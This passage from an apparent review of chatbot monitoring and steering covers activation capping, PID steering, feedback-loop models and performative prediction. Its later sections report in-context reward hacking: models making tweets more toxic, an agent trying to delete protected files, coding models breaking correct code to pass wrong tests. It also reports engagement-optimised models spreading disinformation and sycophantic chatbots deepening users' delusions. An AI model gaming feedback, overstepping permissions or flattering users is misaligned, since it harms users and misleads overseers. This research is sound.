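She should also compare triggered interventions with the same number of interventions at random moments, which the Aura study did not do. *VERS* (2026) made this comparison on reasoning problems, with steering that suppresses a model's doubt to shorten its reasoning. A probe paused the steering when the model seemed about to start a useful check. Accuracy was 86.75 percent with the probe and 87.75 percent with random pauses, so using the probe to time the pauses did not help.

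### General reminder or specific correction

Content mattered more than timing in the role-play experiment. Repeating the full description slowed the decline by 0.28 points per checkpoint more than the short reminder did. For the student with moderate ADHD, the reminder had no significant effect. The monitor's tailored instructions worked far better than either the description or the reminder. The 87 percent figure covers only the period after interventions could begin. Over the whole conversation, the median score fell by 6.9 points instead of 21.0, about two-thirds less.

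But Leins and colleagues used the same ratings to trigger the intervention, choose what to correct and score the result. Suppose the judges' rating of how often the student interrupts people falls below its starting level. The monitor tells the student to interrupt, the student does so, and the rating goes back up. The rating would rise whether the student had become more convincing or had become a caricature working through a list of symptoms. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions may have optimised the student's behaviour for the questionnaire. The same models also played the student and judged it, and although they agreed closely with one another, they could all be wrong in the same way.

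The targets were the student's own ratings at the first checkpoint, so an unconvincing start would have become the target. The experiment therefore shows that monitor-written instructions can hold a rating steady. Testing whether they keep the student true to the role would require human observers or a second questionnaire that the monitor never sees. It is also unclear what kept the ratings steady, because the monitor saw the recent conversation as well as the ratings, and no condition gave its instructions on a schedule.

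A correction can also work for reasons unrelated to its content. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it the output format they wanted. This restored the usual manner in nearly every model. However, the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the test questions were about preferences, so it partly supplied the answers. When they tried the exchange on four other output formats, compliance rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of the assistant's character worked equally well. A designer can test her own corrections against a neutral interruption, and if the interruption works as well, she can drop the monitor that writes the corrections.

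### Graded responses in the Silicon Mirror

A system can also respond more forcefully as the reading rises. Shah (2026), in *The Silicon Mirror*, applies this idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The system estimates from the conversation how much pressure the user is putting on the model to agree, and calculates a risk score:

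R = min(1, (0.3 × a + 0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × c) × M + B)

Here, a is how strongly the user expects agreement, s is the user's scepticism and c is the user's confidence in a mistaken belief, all between 0 and 1. M is a multiplier for persuasion tactics such as pleading or citing fake research. B adds 0.03 for every turn after the third, up to 0.15. The system estimates these traits by matching patterns in the text and smooths the values across several messages.

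At a score of 0.7 or below, the model gets a default prompt that asks for balanced help and gentle correction. Between 0.7 and 0.9, a firmer prompt tells the model to put accuracy before agreeableness. Above 0.9, the model has to identify the false claim, present the evidence against it and explain why agreeing would do harm. The system also withholds some of its background material at higher scores, on the theory that summaries of relationships are easier to twist than raw facts. A second model call then checks the draft and can require up to two rewrites.

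If M = 1, a user with a = 0.8, s = 0.2 and c = 0.9 scores 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.27 = 0.67, so the default prompt applies. If the user's attitude stays the same, B reaches 0.06 at turn 5, which raises the score to 0.73 and triggers the firmer prompt. The trigger therefore depends partly on the number of turns. Shah set the weights by hand and did not test alternatives.

In each of the main test's 437 scenarios, a user pressed a common misconception over three turns. Sycophantic replies fell from 9.6 to 1.4 percent on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 46.0 to 14.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model judged its own replies, though Gemini agreed with Claude's verdict in 149 of the 150 cases it rechecked.

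Shah also tried a plain instruction to be truthful, with no measurement. On Claude, it reduced the rate of sycophantic replies to 2.1 percent. That was nine replies, compared with six for the full system, a difference too small to mean much. On Gemini, the rate was 8.5 percent with the plain instruction, lower than with the full system.

On Gemini, the risk score stayed near 0.36, so the firmer prompts were never used and the improvement must have come from the default prompt. Shah suggests that the text patterns, developed on conversations with Claude, did not fit conversations with Gemini. This is a little puzzling, because the score is meant to describe the user and the scenarios were the same. In a separate check on 100 of these misconceptions, the detector triggered the firmer treatment in only 7 percent, so the default prompt may also account for much of the improvement on Claude. An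 evaluation of a graded system needs to log which level was active at each turn and compare the system with a plain, constant instruction.

### Instructions or activation steering

An instruction has to compete with everything else in the conversation. Activation steering changes the model's internal activity directly. In its usual form, the designer collects examples with and without some behaviour, averages the model's activity over each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction v. While the model writes, the system adds a multiple of v to the activity h at a chosen layer (models process text through a stack of layers):

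h ← h + α × v

The number α is the steering strength. Steering this way requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary interface usually can't do it.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting worked better overall than activation steering, which matched or beat it only for the most broadly defined behaviours and fell further behind as the target became more specific. If the monitor's instructions in the role-play experiment worked because they were specific, this suggests using prompts for detailed corrections and activation steering for broad properties, such as whether the model is still behaving like an assistant.

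Setting α is difficult because a higher value does not always have a stronger effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved this for a simplified model and checked the predictions on eleven language models. As α increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. Words that belong to the target reach their peak later than unrelated words, so in a middle range the steering favours the target and the text remains varied. Beyond that range, a few words dominate the text. The peaks also shift with the context, so a strength chosen on test prompts may be too weak for one user and too strong for another. In a live conversation, correcting too strongly can also make the feedback loop unstable.

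Some methods therefore adjust the steering as they go. *GAPS* (2026) describes one that steers only when the model's activity matches a chosen condition, and another that scales the steering strength with a probe's output. Both methods depend on a reading of the model that may be wrong.

### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a method that sets its own strength. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. After discarding replies that did not play the role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the rest to get one vector per role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activity when answering as itself minus the average of the role vectors. The reading measures how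 far the current activity points along this axis, and a low value means that the model has moved away from its usual character.

To see what lowers the reading, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Drift was most likely after messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded an account of what it feels, asked for a particular author's voice or revealed emotional vulnerability. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous reply. So a model seems to respond mainly to what the user has just written, and a practical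 question can bring it back to its usual character.

Harmful replies were more likely on the turn after a low reading on the axis, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the axis does not separate good characters from bad ones. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful replies.

Activation capping keeps the reading from falling below a minimum τ. At each chosen layer, and for every token, the system makes this change:

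h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading. Suppose τ is 5. If the reading is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the system adds 2 × v and the reading becomes 5. If the reading is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0 and nothing changes. The correction equals the shortfall, and it stops as soon as the reading reaches τ without it.

Lu and colleagues tried several values of τ and several sets of layers. They got the best results by setting τ at the 25th percentile of all the readings they had collected, and by capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, from the middle of the stack towards the end. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that use a role to draw them out, with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, some of whose researchers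 took part, gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent in its own summary. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, so many must still succeed with it.

The real benefit may also be a little smaller than reported, because Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings using the same prompts and benchmarks they used to measure the benefit. The chosen setting may have scored best partly by chance, an effect known as the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

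Anthropic explains that constantly steering a model towards the assistant could damage its abilities, and that capping avoids this by intervening only when the reading leaves the normal range. However, Lu and colleagues report that their threshold, τ, is at about the average reading of ordinary assistant replies. Many ordinary replies must fall below that average, so the cap probably adjusts a good number that have nothing wrong with them. The benchmarks suggest that this does little harm to the abilities they test, but none of them tests fiction. Requests for an author's voice lower the reading, so capping could make a model a duller writer.

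The capped models also did better in several long conversations. In one, a user came to believe he was awakening a conscious AI, and uncapped Qwen told him he was a pioneer. With capping, it hedged and steered him towards healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages in both versions, which makes the replies easy to compare but prevents the user's messages from changing in response to them. A real user might have calmed down, argued or left after a more guarded reply. The models are also well behind the frontier, so it is unclear how capping would perform in the strongest current ones.

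### PID steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, take their rule for setting the correction from engineering. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industry and robotics, calculates a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. In their version,

u(k) = Kp × r(k) + Ki × [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + Kd × [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

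The error r(k) is the difference between the model's average activity at layer k on examples of desired text and its average activity there on examples of unwanted text. The correction u(k) is the steering vector at that layer, and the three constants set the weight of each term.

The proportional term, scaled by Kp, responds to the present error. If something keeps pushing the system off target, the correction shrinks with the error until it only balances the push, so some error remains. Nguyen and colleagues show that several popular steering methods are proportional controllers and have this leftover error.

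The integral term, weighted by Ki, adds up past errors. A small, persistent error therefore produces a growing correction until the error disappears, except for any part that steering can't remove. The sum remains when the error reaches zero, so the correction can overshoot. The derivative term, weighted by Kd, reduces the overshoot by weakening the correction when the error is falling quickly.

For a single direction, suppose the error goes from 4 to 3 to 2 and the constants are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The proportional term is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the integral term is 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7 and the derivative term is 0.05 × (2 − 3) = −0.05, for a total of 1.65.

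In a test of toxic language, the full controller cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.17 to 0.51 percent on the small model Gemma2-2B, and from 5.80 to 0.72 percent on Llama3-8B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 on Llama. The best proportional method cut toxic outputs to 0.68 percent on Gemma and 1.21 percent on Llama, and the margins of error overlap with the full controller's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from steering layer by layer, with a modest gain from the controller's two extra terms.

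The steps k count layers within the model and the errors come from fixed sets of example prompts, so the feedback in the title does not involve the user. A designer could use the same law with k counting conversation turns and r measuring the distance between, say, a frustration score and its target, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test that. In that design, faults in the score would carry over to the control terms. A single false alarm would make the derivative term jump, and if a user's clipped style always registered as frustration, the integral term would keep growing.

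### Side effects on reasoning and evidence

Toxicity scores and knowledge tests can miss changes in how a model argues. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They steered for 11 behaviours, such as a preference for immediate rewards, and had a language model score every answer on 15 features of the writing. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature, 86 percent showed a significant change.

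Ambiguity rose in 94 percent of its tests and contradiction in 91 percent. Support for claims fell significantly in 49 percent of tests and rose in 33 percent. Depth of reasoning fell in Llama and Gemma but rose in Qwen, so a designer can't assume that a side effect found in one model will appear in another. Perplexity, the usual automatic check on fluency, correlated only weakly or moderately with these features and would have missed many of the changes.

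For the student who confuses two statistical terms, a vector that makes the chatbot warmer might also remove the worked example from its explanation, and her frustration score could still improve.

Adarsh and colleagues tried to repair the damage with a second vector for the lost feature. It restored the original level in 78 percent of the cases they selected, and about 93 percent of answers kept the intended behaviour. The repair worked 96 percent of the time when removing unwanted reasoning, but only 63 percent when restoring lost reasoning. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose answers they already knew had changed from one extreme to the other, and raised the strength of the second vector for each answer until it worked. A live system would have to detect the damage and pick a strength in advance. Of 484 successful repairs that the researchers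 read, 74 percent were clean and 16 percent contained repetition. For now, it seems simpler to compare a sample of steered and unsteered replies by hand, and to steer less if the reasoning has suffered.

### Learning from how past conversations shifted

A designer can look for replies that preceded improvement in earlier conversations instead of choosing the intervention herself. *How Candidly Built State-Aware Agent Harnesses with LangSmith* (Levine and Hendershott, 2026) describes such a system at Candidly, whose chatbot Cait gives financial guidance. This is the company's own account, published on the blog of the firm whose software it uses.

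The statistical model assumes that at each turn the user is in one of a few hidden states. It infers the state from the user's messages and estimates how features of Cait's replies are associated with movement to another state. Fitting it to thousands of conversations produced four states. Users were engaged in 53 percent of turns, wrote long and detailed messages in 7 percent, let Cait do most of the explaining in 17 percent and were disengaging in 23 percent. About 78 percent of conversations in the most engaged state were resolved, compared with about 30 percent in the disengaging state.

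The same kind of reply was associated with different outcomes depending on the user's state. Keeping to the topic was associated with continued engagement among engaged users, but disengaging users tended to remain disengaged. An average over all users would have hidden this difference. Levine and Hendershott turned these patterns into rules, such as adding a call to action when a user is writing detailed messages. They report that the resulting policy cuts the share of disengaging turns from 23 to 11 percent, but this figure comes from the fitted model, which assumes that the replies cause the shifts between states.

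Past conversations can't establish this, because Cait's replies depended on what users wrote. Suppose 100 users are in the detailed state, half of them have decided what to do, and 90 percent of the decided users and 50 percent of the undecided ones would stay engaged whatever Cait writes. If Cait adds a call to action for 40 decided users and 10 undecided ones, 41 of those 50 stay engaged, or 82 percent. The other 50 users include 10 who are decided and 40 who are undecided, and 29 of them stay engaged, or 58 percent. The call to action appears to raise engagement by 24 percentage points, although it has no effect.

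Something similar may explain one of Candidly's strongest predictors, the overlap in wording between Cait's reply and the user's message. A user who is about to leave and types "ok" gives Cait almost no words to repeat. Low overlap may therefore be a result of disengagement, in which case a rule that makes Cait repeat the user's words would not re-engage anyone.

Levine and Hendershott recognise the problem and describe a remedy: randomly assign users to the old behaviour or the new policy and compare the outcomes. They report no results from such a test in their June 2026 account. The choice of outcome also matters. Candidly's labelling rules treat linking an account or starting a savings plan as a clear sign of how a conversation ended. If these steps count as resolution, a policy could raise the resolution rate by pushing people towards the company's products, even if it didn't answer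 their questions.

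## Checking whether the loop amplifies its own errors

A reply that helps once can do harm if the system keeps repeating it, so the designer needs to know whether an error shrinks or grows with each pass through the conversation loop. Simple arithmetic shows what this depends on, and experiments on models and people give a rough idea of what happens in real conversations.

### A small model of the loop

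The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real system. Zero distress is the user's usual level, and a negative value means that she is unusually calm. At each turn,

reading = distress + bias

response = k × reading

distress next turn = a × distress + c × response

Here a is the share of her distress that would carry over to the next turn if the system did nothing, and k is how strongly the system responds. The effect of the response on her is c, which is negative if it soothes her and positive if it upsets her. An effusive apology for a small mistake might well have a positive c. The bias is a constant error in the detector. If it is zero, the three lines reduce to

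distress next turn = (a + c × k) × distress

Each pass round the loop multiplies any deviation by the factor in brackets, called the loop gain. Deviations die out if the gain lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a is 0.8 and the user's distress starts at 1.

| Effect of response (c) | Strength (k) | Loop gain | Distress over the next four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 |
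| 0.3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 |
| −0.3 | 6 | −1.0 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |

In the second row, the response upsets her, so her distress grows by 10 percent a turn when it would otherwise have faded. In the third row, the response soothes her, and her distress halves each turn. In the last row, the same soothing response is six times as strong and overshoots. The system then classifies her as too calm and pushes the other way, so she swings back and forth without settling. If k is above 6, the swings grow.

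The best setting for this user is about k = 2.7, which removes her distress in one turn. But a and c differ between people, and nobody knows them in advance. For someone who reacts twice as strongly (c = −0.6), the swings already persist at k = 3, so a cautious designer would set k well below the best value for the average user.

Delay makes overshooting more likely. If the system responds to the previous turn's reading instead of the current one, the limit for the first user falls from 6 to about 3.3. Smoothing the readings or waiting for a second alarm reduces false alarms, but both add delay, so a designer who uses either may need to make the system's response gentler.

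A user's distress can't grow forever, and the user can leave, so a gain above 1 would probably show up as readings stuck near the top of the scale or as abandoned conversations.

### A false alarm that comes true

A gain below 1 doesn't make a loop safe. Take a calm user with a = 0.8, c = 0.1 and k = 1, and a detector with a bias of 0.5. The response upsets her only slightly, and the loop gain is 0.9. At the first turn her distress is 0, but the reading is 0.5, so the system responds and her distress rises to 0.05. From then on,

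distress next turn = 0.9 × distress + 0.05

Her distress climbs until it settles at 0.5, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. By then the reading is 1.0.

The responses caused all of the user's distress, but to a designer reading the logs, the detector would seem to have caught the problem early. The readings start at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.64, and reach 0.83 after ten turns. If the system alerts a supervisor at 0.7, the alert comes after five turns, and the supervisor finds someone who really is a little upset. Asking the user would also seem to confirm the alarm.

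A quite different conversation could leave exactly the same log. Suppose the detector has no bias and the user arrives with a distress of 0.5. An unsolved problem adds 0.1 at every turn, none of her distress fades by itself (a = 1), and the responses help (c = −0.1). In both conversations,

next reading = 0.9 × reading + 0.1

Without the steering, the first user would feel no distress, while the second user's distress would rise by 0.1 a turn without limit. The designer can't tell the two users apart from the readings, however many she collects, because the response is always the same multiple of the reading.

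She has to vary the response independently of the reading, for example by leaving a random share of conversations unsteered. She could also add a single false reading to randomly chosen test conversations and compare their later turns with those of the other test conversations. In the model, an error of size e changes distress at the next turn by c × k × e, and the difference shrinks by the loop gain each turn. An error of 0.5 in the first conversation would add 0.05, then 0.045, then about 0.04. She can tell whether the response helps from the direction of the difference, and work out the loop gain from how fast it fades. A constant bias cancels out because it affects both groups equally. It would be sensible to do this first with simulated users and consenting testers, and only with mild responses.

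A false alarm can also look like a success. If the response soothes the calm user (c = −0.1) and the detector has the same bias, the reading falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so the dashboard shows the system relieving distress that the user never had.

### Predictions that change their own data

The training loop can confirm its own errors too. Suppose a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative, meaning that acting on them changes what they predict. When the bank retrains its model on the resulting defaults, the data include the effect of its earlier decisions.

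Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable prediction rules from optimal ones. A stable rule has the lowest error of any rule on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same rule. An optimal rule has the lowest error when each rule is measured on its own data.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same mathematics works for distress. Suppose a system forecasts whether users who write tersely will be distressed at the next turn, and a forecast of distress makes distress more likely:

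forecast = 0.5 + θ

actual chance = 0.7 + 0.2 × θ

Suppose the company adjusts θ so that each new version forecasts the rate observed under the last one. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 and settles at 0.25. The system then forecasts distress for 75 percent of these users, and 75 percent become distressed. The forecast looks perfectly calibrated, even though only 70 percent would have become distressed under a 50-50 forecast.

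The optimal rule, meaning the one with the smallest average squared difference between forecast and outcome, has θ = 1/3. It forecasts that 83 percent of users will become distressed, and 77 percent do. The forecast is too high, but the error still falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50 percent. A company that rewarded its detector purely for accuracy would therefore have a small incentive to upset its users. This measure of error doesn't include the harm of distress, so the company would have to account for that separately.

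Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining converges on a single stable rule. The condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises, so when γ is high, even small departures from the best rule raise the loss noticeably. β limits how fast the loss's slope can change as the rule or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most ε × β / γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the gain of the training loop. In the distress example the gain is 0.2, so each new version closes four-fifths of the remaining distance.

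If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. The practical danger is that a successful intervention removes the evidence that anyone needed it. Suppose a system forecasts distress and intervenes, preventing all of it. The new data show no distress, so the next version forecasts none and leaves users alone. They become distressed, and the version after that forecasts distress again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that alternates this way forever.

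A loop that converges may still settle on a bad rule. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable rules converge on the rule with the highest error. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), covers newer methods that reach stability faster, for instance by combining the results of several earlier rounds of training, but this doesn't help if the stable rule is bad. To find out whether it is, the company has to deploy different rules to different users and compare how the users fare.

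### Gaming without retraining

A model can also start to game a measure while its weights stay fixed. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking happens when a model improves its results on an objective over successive rounds of feedback and causes harmful side effects in the process. The objective may be stated in the model's instructions or only implied.

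Pan and colleagues identified two processes by which feedback can lead a model to cause harm. In output refinement, the model revises what it writes. In their example, an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In policy refinement, the model changes its plan of action, such as when an agent that cannot finish a task tries to delete protected files. They point out that a fixed set of test questions misses both processes, because the harm appears only after the model's output returns to it as feedback.

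In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tweet task with four models. They tested their own method, LCO, and two existing safeguards, one in which the model checks its own output and one in which a prompt puts safety ahead of the task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which toxicity tended to rise.

| Model | No safeguard | Self-check | Safety-first prompt | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
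| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 58.8 | 42.1 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0 | 57.9 | 70.0 | 52.6 |

If toxicity moved at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so these figures should be compared with 50 percent. GPT-3.5 is barely above that level and Llama is far above it, although each Llama figure appears to come from only about 20 runs.

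GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, and the largest model did worst. One likely reason is that more capable models are better at working out what attracts attention. The safety-first prompt halved the figure for Qwen but hardly changed it for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues argue that users can't list every side effect in advance and that the pressure comes from the task itself, so a filter has no malicious request to catch. The feedback also favours the more provocative draft in every round, which works against a general warning.

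LCO has the model write three to five constraints for the task before it starts. The model then writes several drafts, combines and rewrites them, and picks one that is safe and effective. An automatic toxicity score helps select the drafts, so part of the improvement may not hold under a different scorer. Writing the constraints without the later steps lowered GPT-4's figure to 41.7 percent, close to the full method's 36.7 percent. This matters for a live chatbot because, on a set of tool-using tasks, the recommended version of LCO made about 24 model calls per task instead of 5 and took 9.3 seconds instead of 2.6.

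On those tool-using tasks, models without a safeguard acted unsafely in 22 to 33 percent of cases. Tool failures seemed to raise the rate, but only up to a point. GPT-3.5 acted unsafely in 10 percent of cases when the simulated tools never failed and 32 percent when they could fail up to twice. With up to three failures, the rate fell to 8 percent, perhaps because the model gave up. In a steered conversation, a message that the customer is still frustrated could have the same effect as a tool failure. After the second such message, a support chatbot might offer a refund that the company's rules forbid.

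Newer models have a similar weakness. *COBALT* (2026) tested coding models by giving them incorrect test cases as feedback on their programs. Even the latest models often changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test. Similarly, if a chatbot has just explained standard error well and a false alarm means it is told in a hidden instruction that the student is confused, it may replace the good explanation with a worse one.

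The risk is greater when a company also optimises the model for its audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models for simulated audiences and found that a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

A designer can check for in-context reward hacking using the set-up in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). One model writes a text, a second model scores it and gives feedback, and the first revises it in the same context. People score the drafts separately. If the second model's scores increasingly exceed the human scores over successive rounds, the first model is learning to produce text that the second model overrates. For a steered chatbot, the designer would plot the frustration score and human ratings of the replies turn by turn and look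 for where they diverge.

### What experiments on people have measured

The user is also part of the loop, and a user's reactions are harder to test than a model's. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured some of these reactions directly in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 people talk to a chatbot about topics such as gratitude, guilt or depression, and 193 others write journal entries on the same topics. On nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, and the difference was largest for the unpleasant topics.

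A separate model scored the tone of each side's text from 0 to 10. Averaged over a conversation, the chatbot's tone followed the user's:

chatbot's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's tone

When a user's tone is 2, the chatbot's is about 5.1, and when the user's is 8, the chatbot's is about 8.6. The chatbot's tone therefore rises and falls with the user's, but by less. On unpleasant topics, users' tone rose by nearly a point per exchange. The loop seems to damp low mood, although some of the rise may have happened anyway. The instructions had just asked people to describe something painful, so they may have been returning to their usual mood. The slight fall in tone on pleasant topics fits that explanation. Conversations also lasted about five minutes, compared with about one minute for journal entries, so the chatbot's users had more time to recover.

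A warmer style need not change the user much. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared an engaging voice with a neutral one. The engaging one gave more emotional cues, but users did not necessarily respond to it more. In the small model, c can be close to zero even when the intervention is obvious in the transcript.

The clearest evidence of amplification comes from a task about faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look at groups of twelve faces for half a second and judge whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers labeled groups "more sad" 65 percent of the time. New participants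 then gave their own answer to each group before seeing the network's. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61 percent of the time by the last block of trials.

The same chain produced no such increase when people replaced the network. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of cases when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11 percent when another person did. Part of this difference came from participants' belief that the source was an AI, and part from the network's more biased answers.

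A bias of 3 percentage points grew to 11 after one pass. That suggests a gain well above 1, but Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so we don't know what a second pass would do. They also used a simple visual task, on which people had little reason to trust their own judgement.

When the network's training labels were accurate apart from a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt without enlarging it. When the labels were random with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If a network has little else to learn from, always giving the more common answer is the best it can do. Emotion labels for text tend to be noisy, so a distress detector trained on them could greatly amplify annotators' slight tendency to see distress.

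The loop can also reduce users' errors. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased one made their estimates more biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people noticed the biased one's influence less, so asking users whether steering has affected them is a poor way to find out.

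### Delusional conversations

Nobody can ethically run an experiment that drives people into delusion, so the evidence on real cases comes from records. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people, most of them recruited through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15 percent of the users' messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

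They then fitted a model in which each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model measures this effect in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Strength before fading | Half-life in turns | Average build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
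| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was weaker at first but lasted longer and built up, until on average it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message. Mehta and colleagues compare this effect of the chatbot on itself to a flywheel. Their statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

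This evidence concerns the order of messages and doesn't prove that one caused another. A conversation that stays on a delusional topic for an hour will contain runs of delusional messages from both sides, and the fitted model could count some of that as influence. Human raters also judged that about a third of the user messages flagged as delusional were not delusional, and the sample consists of severe cases.

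The finding still suggests a weakness in systems that monitor only the user. Suppose a chatbot has told someone that he has discovered a new law of physics, and he then writes a few calm messages. His distress reading would be low, but the chatbot's earlier claim would stay in its context and shape what it writes next. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has produced a harmful message. A tester can insert such a message into a test conversation and count how many turns pass before the replies return to normal.

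### What simulations add

Unlike records, simulations let researchers change one factor at a time. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who weighs evidence perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, she states an opinion drawn from her current belief, and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever best supports her opinion, even if it has to invent a fact.

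Each report multiplies the odds she assigns to the claim by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so moving her from undecided to 99 percent certain takes twelve more reports on one side than on the other. She almost never became that certain of the false claim within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but she did in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic a tenth of the time raised the rate measurably.

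Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helped but did not solve the problem. When the user states the false claim, a randomly chosen fact supports it 40 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 percent. A truthful chatbot that chooses which facts to mention can therefore push a convinced user further from the truth in most rounds. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic also protected the user, but not completely.

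An intervention can produce the same selection by accident. If users sound frustrated when the chatbot contradicts them, and the frustration rule makes the next reply more accommodating, the rule steers the chatbot towards facts that support what they already believe. The frustration score would fall while users became more confident and less accurate.

In *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six characters. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. Because the user was simulated, the results show how the model reacts to paranoid text, but not how strongly a person would react to the chatbot's replies.

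Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, extend the idea to a whole population. One AI learns from its users' beliefs and broadcasts a summary, which the users treat as independent evidence although it partly repeats their own views. With N participants including the AI, a trust of λ₁ by the AI in each user and λ₂ by each user in the AI, the threshold is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

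Everyone's beliefs converge on the truth up to that value and on something false above it. With 100 users, they converge on something false if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues note that trust in any one source tends to shrink as the group grows. Real users also check facts elsewhere, which the model leaves out. In records of real ChatGPT use, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out. This fits the hypothesis, but in some cases variety increased over time, and a new version may attract different users or tasks.

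### What the user takes into the next conversation

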